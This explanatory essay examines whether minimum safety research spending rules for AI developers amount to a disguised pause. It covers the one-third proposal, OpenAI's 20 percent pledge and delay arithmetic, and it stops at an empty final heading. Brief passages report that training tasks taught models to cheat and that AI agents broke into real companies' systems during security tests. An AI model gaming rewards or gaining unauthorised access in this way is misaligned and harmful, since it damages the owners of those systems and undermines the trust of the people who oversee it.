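# Are Minimum Safety Spending Rules for AI Developers a Hidden Pause? The Arguments and the Evidence

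## What is a safety research floor, and why would anyone call it a pause?

A safety research floor is a rule or agreement that requires AI developers to devote at least a set share of their research resources to safety. Those resources may be money, staff or computing power ("compute"), meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Safety research is work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend, examining what happens inside them, and testing them for dangerous abilities. Capability research aims to make the systems more capable. Most proposals apply to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

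A safety research floor requires an AI developer to use at least a set percentage of its chips for safety research. A high floor would slow the development of stronger models, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a model at the same time. With a 5 percent floor, a developer could carry on much as before, but with a 95 percent floor it would have almost no chips left for building better systems. People disagree about where between those numbers the floor becomes a slowdown, and about whether slowing development is the rule's purpose.

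### A share of what?

A percentage means little until someone fixes both halves of the fraction. Two researchers, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a format in which companies would disclose how they use their compute, and they illustrate it with an invented company. That company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 4 percent on other research. Serving customers takes 21 percent, of which 2 points also feed back into training. Automatic monitors that watch for misuse take 4 percent, and 7 percent sits idle. Simple arithmetic on those figures gives four different safety shares for the same company doing the same work:

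| What counts as safety | Out of what | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capability | All compute | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capability | Research compute only | 6% |
| That research plus misuse monitors | All compute | 8% |
| That research plus misuse monitors | Research compute plus monitors | 11% |

Under a 10 percent floor, this company complies on the last reading and falls short by more than half on the first. Whether the rule counts customer use matters just as much at higher levels. If the floor is one third of all compute, the company must devote 33 percent of its compute to safety. If it is one third of research compute, which excludes the chips that answer customers' questions, the company must devote about 23 percent of its total. Growth in customer use would also raise the obligation under the first rule but not under the second.

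A safety research floor also needs a rule for which work counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Much real safety work would fail that test. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, expects most research to be a mixture of the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) therefore suggests counting compute as safety compute if the company publishes the resulting code and findings or donates the compute to outside nonprofits.

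Money is the natural unit for public funders, since a science agency has grants to hand out but few chips. Headcount is probably the weakest unit, because a company can hire safety researchers and then deny them the chips their experiments need, as members of one OpenAI team say happened to them. Headcount also becomes less meaningful as companies hand more of the research to AI systems.

Proposals also differ in timing. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies secretly spent it all on capabilities, and move to about 25 percent once auditors had learned how to run the scheme. A forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would tie the obligation to AI progress. It would require 25 percent of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more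 after that. The index combines results from many benchmarks, and ptd puts the strongest public model at 169.

### The one-third proposal

The best-known floor came from academics. In October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper whose final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024. The group included Andrew Yao, who, like Bengio and Hinton, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. The group estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, and called on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budget into a list of research problems and into "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

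In that sentence, the authors ask companies and public research funders, not legislators, to commit a share of their AI research and development budgets. They did want laws to require registration of frontier systems, protect whistleblowers, give outside auditors access and impose liability for foreseeable harm. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it "in response to worrying capabilities". They asked for the spending floor and the standing power to stop development separately, but they connect the two in one place. If making AI reliably safe remains too difficult, they write, "extreme governance measures would be needed" to prevent competitors from cutting corners. On that reasoning, spending on safety research is partly a way to avoid needing a halt.

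Their definition of safety is broad. It includes problems they think need breakthroughs: overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, making systems behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias and reflecting the values of the people affected, and preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or in laboratories. It also includes tools for governance: measuring dangerous capabilities, checking whether a model would use them, assessing risk in a social setting, and building defences against misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

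They support the fraction with one comparison and no calculation, saying that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if roughly another third goes to neither purpose. If everything outside safety were capability research, capability research would get twice as much as safety.

The proposal has also changed as others repeated it. In October 2023, Insurance Journal correctly described it as one third of AI research and development funding from companies and governments. The press release for the *Science* version, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, instead describes it as at least one-third "of their budgets". That is a far larger demand for a company whose budget also covers advertising, phones and warehouses, and the authors never made it.

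### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, three months before the one-third proposal, OpenAI volunteered something close to a floor. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

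OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed quantity, while developers' compute grows quickly. In Gan's (2026) economic model of AI regulation, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a fifth of today's compute is 5 percent of the company's total after one year and a little over 1 percent after two. The pledged compute was for the research problem, and OpenAI said it expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute. The pledge was also in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current products, misuse, bias and economic disruption, much of which Bengio and colleagues would count towards their third. The 20 percent and the one-third therefore measure different things against different bases, and nobody can rank them by size.

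Within the month, Shapira objected to the promise in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, published in The Information, a technology news site. Shapira argued that a company with such worries should stop.

The pledge lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Goldman (2024), writing in Fortune, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. Four days later, also in Fortune, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured. The team got far less through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses each quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish some work, including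 experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". The sources agreed about the shortfall but not about when the trouble began. One dated it to before the November 2023 board fight in which Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, and five said it worsened afterwards. Their evidence is incomplete because they described what the team received, while the pledge covered the problem, so OpenAI could in principle have pointed to alignment work elsewhere in the company. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later figure is available only second-hand. daily.dev's *Sam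 Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, says the team received 1 to 2 percent.

The most useful detail in Kahn's account for anyone designing a floor is that, according to one source, OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk at the end. Under that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team. The wording has since become looser. According to ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record kept by a small commercial service that archives company policies, OpenAI still claimed an established Superalignment team and "20% of our compute" on its safety page on 12 May 2026, with no mention of a date.

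### Does any government require one?

As of early December 2026, no known law, bill or international statement set a safety research floor. The recent official texts instead commit developers to procedures.

The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, it contains four voluntary commitments: internal controls to monitor models, an internal team to oversee those controls, independent outside assessments, and a board committee to receive the reports. None sets a minimum share of resources for safety, and a team of any size would satisfy the second. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that the White House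 had since set deadlines for all four, at the end of December and the end of January 2027, and that the consequences of missing them were unknown.

LaCasse also describes the ten Dumfries House Principles, which several developers signed in Britain after a meeting with King Charles III. They concern human control, honesty, fairness and the environment. He also summarizes the legislative framework that Bill Gates put to Congress the same week, which covers human oversight, children's safety, disclosure and a standalone regulator. He doesn't mention a required share of spending for safety in either.

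Most policy organisations have not recommended a floor either, so floors exist only as proposals and one abandoned pledge. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made 23 recommendations in 2026 on the automation of AI research, and none of them is a minimum safety share. Dean and Larsen would start by asking companies to publish their compute allocation alongside the safety frameworks they already produce under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

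### Floors, pauses, licences, tests and pacing

Since so much of the public argument concerns other measures, it helps to set them side by side.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Does capability research stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research floor | Give safety at least a set share of research money, staff or compute | Depends on the share and on what gives way |
| Pause, or moratorium | Stop training systems above some level of capability | Yes, above that level |
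| Licence | Get permission before building or releasing certain systems | Only where the regulator refuses |
| Testing requirement | Check models for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders do so | Only if a bad result has consequences |
| Pacing | Keep frontier development to a controlled speed | It slows; it need not stop |

A pause is the clearest of these. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on access to chips that would prevent anyone from training dangerously powerful systems. One of its authors, Joep Meindertsma, is from the campaign group PauseAI. Enforcing these controls would not require working out the purpose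 of a given experiment.

"Pacing" is the vaguest term and, in 2026, the most common. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project takes this to mean controlling when systems above a given capability arrive. IFP calls the word vague and narrows it to identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and, once a developer crosses a threshold, encouraging it to move resources from that work into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. Under IFP's version, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), includes outside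 evaluators with employee-like access, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among leading companies, and, hardest of all, an international "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. These are statements about speed and oversight, so they should not be quoted as endorsements of a minimum safety share.

A floor can still be used to slow capability research, so there is some basis for confusing it with a pause. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his paper on risk ceilings, Gan (2026) starts from a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. (He assumed this split, though he notes that Anthropic reported a safety share of about 6 percent of research compute for one week of 2026.) A floor of 25 percent of all compute would require this developer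 to move 20 points to safety. If it takes them from customers, leaving 25 percent for serving them, capability advances in Gan's model arrive exactly when they would have without the floor, but customers get less service. If it takes them from capability research, leaving 30 percent there, the advances come later. A rule that fixes only the safety share leaves this choice to the developer.

The AI Futures Project's August plan would remove the choice by pairing the 25 percent safety minimum with a second minimum, 70 percent of compute for outside customers. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of its share in Gan's starting split. Most of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum. According to a footnote in the plan, the customer minimum alone would be enough to pace the frontier, while the safety minimum alone would do so only "if it were set high enough". The AI Futures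 Project accepts that a rule reserving 100 percent of compute for customers "essentially amounts to a pause".

A safety floor has the same kind of limit. One of the pauses Gan models forbids dedicated capability research and moves the freed compute into safety. With his starting split, safety then gets 55 percent of compute and customers keep their usual 45. If a developer under a 55 percent safety floor refused to cut its customers' share, it would end up with the same split, even though the rule made no mention of a pause.

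There are three ways to describe a safety research floor. Supporters call it a prudent investment. They argue that AI is dangerous, that research to make it safer is short of resources, and that a minimum share corrects this. Some pause advocates, who openly call for a halt to more capable AI, see a floor as a weak substitute for a moratorium, but one that companies and governments might accept. The forum writer ptd thinks the 25 percent figure is "obviously, not enough" but wants it anyway, as a precedent for "a more sophisticated pause". The third description is a "backdoor pause", a safety rule whose real purpose is to slow AI without saying so. Many of the critics who suspect such hidden slowdowns are accelerationists, who hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that delay does harm. Their published complaints concern pauses, pacing, licensing and mandatory testing. No prominent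 critic appears to have attacked safety research floors by name, so applying the charge to floors extends what they have said. The AI Futures Project proposed its floor openly, in a post about how to pace the US frontier.

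## How much would a floor slow AI development?

A safety research floor of the size people have proposed would probably cause a one-time delay in AI development of a few weeks to a few months. A floor that left almost nothing for capability research would delay it by more than a year. Both estimates come from a simple formula that uses only the share a developer spends on safety before and after the rule and how fast its computing power grows.

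### Working out the delay

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its total compute grows fivefold every year. It spends 10 percent of that compute on safety and the other 90 percent on capability research. Then a rule raises the safety share to one third, the level Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed. Capability research drops from 90,000 chips to about 66,700. But two thirds of the chips the developer adds also go to capability research, so it is back to 90,000 chips when the total reaches 135,000, which takes 68 days.

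The same steps work for any shares and any growth rate. Call the yearly growth factor g, the old safety share s0 and the new one s1. Capability research has to grow by a factor of (1 − s0) / (1 − s1) to get back to where it was. A quantity that multiplies by g each year takes ln(F) / ln(g) years to grow by a factor F, where ln is the natural logarithm. So:

delay in years = ln[(1 − s0) / (1 − s1)] / ln(g)

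With g = 5, going from 10 to 20 percent costs about 27 days.

In the one-third example, on every later date the developer has the capability compute it would otherwise have had 68 days earlier. The delay doesn't lengthen, because the floor takes the same fraction of the total each year and growth needs the same time to make up for it. By contrast, a rule that cut the growth of compute from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year would put the developer another 24 days behind every year for as long as it lasted.

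Even the one-time delay would build up gradually, because a new model draws on months of earlier research as well as current work. If capability depends on all the compute a developer has ever used for capability research, the one-third floor would leave it about 35 days behind after six months, 53 after a year and 65 after two years.

A floor starts to resemble a pause only when it leaves very little compute for capability research. Raising safety's share from 10 to 90 percent cuts capability compute to a ninth of its former level, which takes about 16 months to regain. A 99 percent floor would cause a delay of about 34 months. Each further tenfold cut in capability compute adds another 17 months, and at 100 percent, capability research never resumes.

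In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, provided developers spent it on alignment, the work of getting models to pursue the goals their makers intend. He was discussing coordinated pacing, which he said does not mean halting training. If developers start with a safety share of 10 percent and compute grows fivefold a year, a floor alone would have to be 82 percent to gain one year and 96 percent to gain two.

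### If compute grows more slowly

Everything above depends on fivefold growth, which is fast. With slower growth, a developer needs longer to win back the same lost fraction:

| Safety share rises from 10% to | Compute grows 5× a year | 4× a year | 3× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27 days | 31 days | 39 days | 62 days |
| One third | 68 days | 79 days | 100 days | 158 days |
| 50% | 133 days | 155 days | 195 days | 310 days |
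| 90% | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months | 38 months |

Gan's model, in which a developer's compute doubles every six months, corresponds to the 4× column. There is some reason to expect slower growth, which would mean moving to the right in the table. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year before. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it, and that has a limit. If the five developers together held 40 percent, for instance, they could outgrow the world's supply by a factor of only 2.5 before they had every chip. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold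 a much larger share, perhaps within a few years.

Slower compute growth would lengthen the delay from floors already in force as well as new ones. The developer in the example always has to increase its compute by a factor of 1.35 to catch up, and the time this takes depends on how fast compute is growing. If growth slowed from fivefold to twofold, a developer that was 68 days behind would drift to 158 days behind. The floor therefore causes a one-time delay only if growth stays steady.

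### Where the estimate could be wrong

The formula's biggest simplification is that it counts all compute outside safety as capability research, when developers also use chips to serve customers. A more general version uses capability research's own share of compute before and after the floor, so the delay is ln(share before / share after) / ln(g). For a 25 percent floor applied to Gan's starting split, the simple formula gives 62 days at his growth rate. The true delay could range from nothing, if the extra safety compute all comes from customers, to more than four months, if it all comes from capability research. By the same arithmetic, the AI Futures Project's pair of minimums, which would leave 5 percent for capability research, would delay development by about 20 months.

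The formula also holds only if the floor leaves total compute unchanged. A developer could avoid the delay by buying more chips, but under a one-third floor it would need 35 percent more than it had planned. The delay could also be longer than the formula gives if the company takes the safety compute from customers, because it would lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips. Its compute would then grow more slowly, and the gap would widen each year.

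Safety work sometimes makes models more capable, which would shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production training tasks for roughly a month because some of them were teaching models to cheat. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks because they had problems such as loopholes or faulty set-ups, or didn't work. Anthropic did this for safety, but repairing a broken task plausibly improves a model's skills too. If a quarter of all safety compute had this side benefit, the 68-day delay would shrink to about 48 days.

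The assumption that AI systems don't speed up AI research is the hardest to judge, because they clearly do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company speeding up its work by handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

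Under these conditions, a developer with weaker models also has weaker AI researchers, but in the simplest model a floor still delays reaching a given level of AI by no more than before. Suppose each day's progress equals that day's capability compute multiplied by the productivity of the current AI researchers. A developer then needs the same total capability compute to reach that level, however quickly the researchers improve along the way. The difference in capability on any given day does grow, because a company that is 68 days behind is behind by twice as much if it is improving twice as fast. The delay itself would compound if better models also earned the money for more chips, because the floor would then slow the growth of compute.

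### How much do developers spend on safety now?

The worked example starts from a safety share of 10 percent, which is a round number. Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on the real figure. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. About 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work in the sample week of 13 to 20 July, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*

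Press accounts disagree about what a second number, 12 percent, measures. Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* both present it as safety's share of a smaller pool, the compute for research that AI systems drive. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merges the two numbers into "between 6 to 12%" and says the compute went to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not that research concerned safety. More outlets support the first reading, but the range of 6 to 12 percent is misleading on either one, because 12 percent is not safety's share of all research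 compute. The 6 percent figure is the one comparable to a floor on research compute.

Even the 6 percent figure, which covers one week, needs careful interpretation. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today. Anthropic also expects its numbers "to shift if there were coordination on pacing the frontier".

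The available figure for OpenAI measures the compute added by safety monitoring, not the share of research compute spent on safety. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring, which uses computers to watch what models do, added about 20 percent to the compute needed to run those models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). OpenAI could have this overhead while spending very little on safety research, but the overhead would still slow capability work. If it applied to all of OpenAI's capability research, which the figure does not establish, the same research would need 1.2 times the compute, and the one-time delay would be about 41 days at fivefold annual growth.

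Counting staff gives a lower share for safety than either company's compute figures. For a 2026 piece carried by Mint, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate safety staffing after the developers declined to supply figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, at most 3.4 percent of their combined staff of more than 11,000. Its broad search included people with generic job titles, safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to find flaws). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose job is reducing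 risks from advanced AI.

The staff count and the compute share have different numerators and denominators. Glass.ai's 11,000 includes all of the companies' employees, so hiring salespeople would lower the safety percentage even if research didn't change. Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out the chips that serve customers.

Published research is an even worse guide. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities or other. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Finke doubts that these trends are much evidence of how developers divide their resources. Commenters pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that developers publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so the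 unpublished research is mostly about capabilities.

The starting share affects the delay only modestly. With fivefold growth, a one-third floor delays a developer that starts at 3.4 percent by 84 days, one that starts at 6 percent by 78 days and one that starts at 12 percent by 63 days. The growth rate matters much more, as does whether the chips come from research or from customers.

### What slowing down has cost developers so far

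Anthropic and OpenAI both moved resources towards safety in 2026, and both say that it slowed them down. Their accounts are the closest thing to a real test of the arithmetic, although neither company was complying with a floor.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated researchers out of model training to work on safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. It told each team what it had to achieve before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It responded by pausing some tests, and also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

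The larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A minimum safety share is not among them. He repeated that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", but said developers needed to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

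The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, so these moves would nearly double that number or more, though some of the new work is security and the count is probably too low.

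From Anthropic's starting point of 6 percent, a floor of about 22 percent would cause a six-week delay if compute grows fivefold a year. With fourfold growth, a floor of about 20 percent would cause the same delay. On this measure, Anthropic has volunteered for roughly the delay that a 20 percent floor would cause, and a one-third floor would delay it nearly twice as long.

The comparison is rough. The delay applies to one training run, and the company can improve its existing models in the meantime. If Anthropic keeps adding chips at that pace, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 20 percent more compute than one that starts on time, which makes up for some of the delay. On the other hand, the six weeks may not fully account for the effect of moving more than 100 people away from other work.

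Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". The post doubts the dates but still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would be working on later stages anyway, while RogerDearnaley thought the staff transfers made the slowdown more costly than the delay alone.

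The stock market is not much help in judging the cost. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but an index provider added the company to its global indexes that same day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy its shares.

OpenAI has described its costs less precisely. It paused some frontier training in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was pausing internal training, or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Hours after Amodei's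 second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders published proposals of their own. According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they said that halting the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models had hurt the company competitively, and that it had accepted this without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

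If the two-week August pause had stopped all of OpenAI's capability research, it would have been equivalent to raising the safety share from 10 to about 15 percent. It stopped only part of that research, so the equivalent floor is probably lower. The later pauses are harder to convert into a floor because holding back a release delays customers' access but not necessarily the research behind the next model.

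A delay of 68 days is a small part of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but it is nearly ten weeks, and he regards six weeks as very substantial. If every American developer adopted a one-third floor together, none would need to lose its place to another, though Chinese developers outside the rule would still gain on them. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a 68-day delay would use up between about a fifth and more than a third of a lead that size.

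Other measures in the same debate could slow development more than a floor because their delays recur. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. It wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, according to Tech Trenches. With a 90-day wait, a developer that trained two such models a year could not use its newest model to help build the next one for 180 days a year. Research would continue with older models, so the developer would lose fewer than 180 days of progress each year.

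## Why do supporters call a floor an investment, and do some of them also want a slowdown?

Supporters seldom set out the case for a safety research floor as one argument, but its parts recur in their essays, letters and reports. Put together, they run like this:

1. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals falls behind them, so all developers spend less than would be good for them as a group.
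2. Extra money, staff and chips for safety would make serious accidents less likely.
3. A serious accident, or the public's reaction to one, would cost developers more than the extra safety work.
4. If every developer has to meet the same minimum, none of them falls behind by meeting it.

If all four claims hold, developers get back what a floor makes them spend. The claim about rivals explains why a rule is needed, since companies don't normally need a law to make them invest in something profitable. The AI blogger Mowshowitz thinks safety is already profitable. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that moving resources into it would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", which he thinks are "massively underinvesting". If he is right, developers are making a mistake they could correct themselves, which weakens the case for a mandatory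 floor.

### Which parts of the argument have evidence?

The evidence that competition puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage is mostly testimony. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating but both end up worse off. Some employees describe the same problem in the public comments that seventy signatories left on the July 2026 letter on pacing, a copy of which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition constrains all the labs "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Some commenters work on safety and would benefit from bigger budgets, but Wolverton's job title does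 not suggest that he is one of them.

A count of broken promises would be better evidence than testimony. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would call for caution, then moved them as competition grew. Those thresholds were not budgets, so the count is only indirect evidence about spending.

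By the delay formula, a developer that went alone from Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute to one third would end up roughly 78 days behind where it would otherwise have been. That is a real loss of position in a field where Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the other hand, Anthropic has long sold itself as the careful developer, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, regards it as one of the two companies that dominate the frontier. Amodei gives one reason why caution might set a developer back less than people expect. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. He has an obvious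 stake in this story, and nobody can check it against spending, because the other developers don't publish the share they spend on safety.

There is a little direct evidence that more chips can produce more safety research. The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose 23 recommendations include no minimum safety share, cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent over a similar period of five to seven days. The experiment covered one problem, and Anthropic sells the models, but the result suggests a developer could turn extra compute into safety work without first finding hundreds of specialists.

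The harm from accidents is easier to document than the benefit of preventing them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, OpenAI had to pause model training, according to Altman's account in Axios. Governments can also disrupt developers' work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found its abilities worrying.

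The public backlash is also real, but it is mostly about the local effects of data centres, not AI safety. The Institute for Progress notes that a large majority of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed having an AI data centre in their area, that opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026, and that New York has stopped issuing permits for the largest new ones. It suggests payments to local communities, guaranteed tax revenue and new power supplies as remedies. People who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills won't be won over by a rule that devotes more of its chips to safety.

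In the earlier example, a one-third floor delays a developer by about 68 days. If the accident it guards against would lead to a one-year ban on training, then counting only time, the floor breaks even if it lowers the chance of that ban by 19 percentage points (68 days divided by 365). For a three-year ban, it needs to lower the chance by 6 points. A 20 percent floor, which delays the developer by 27 days, needs to lower the chance of a one-year ban by 7 points. None of the supporters discussed here estimates how far a floor would lower these chances.

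That sum includes only the developers' time. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, most of which would fall on other people. Including that harm makes a floor far easier to justify, but it also means the floor is no longer an investment in the ordinary sense, because the developers pay for a return that goes to the public.

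### Does a common minimum remove the penalty?

A floor removes most of it among the companies covered, though they would not all lose the same amount of time. With fivefold compute growth, a one-third floor lets a developer that already gives safety 12 percent gain three weeks on one that gives it 3.4 percent. Supporters could fairly call that a reward for having been careful, while the rival that fell behind would call it a handicap.

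Companies outside the rule would gain on those it covers. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead over China at about eight months and warns that enforcing a rule only in the United States could disadvantage American companies. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI and signed the July letter, wants any attempt to gain time to be international, enforceable and designed so that countries that stay out don't benefit.

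A voluntary floor may break competition law because rivals would be agreeing to limit what they do. For that reason, Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Each company also has a reason to claim that it meets the minimum while quietly falling short, so complying remains a competitive disadvantage unless outsiders can check.

Of the four claims, the one about accidents being costly has the best support, and the one about a common minimum holds up within a single country. It is plausible that competition holds down safety budgets, and many insiders say it does. The investment case depends most on the claim about how much an extra chip improves safety, which has the least evidence.

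### Would moving resources slow innovation?

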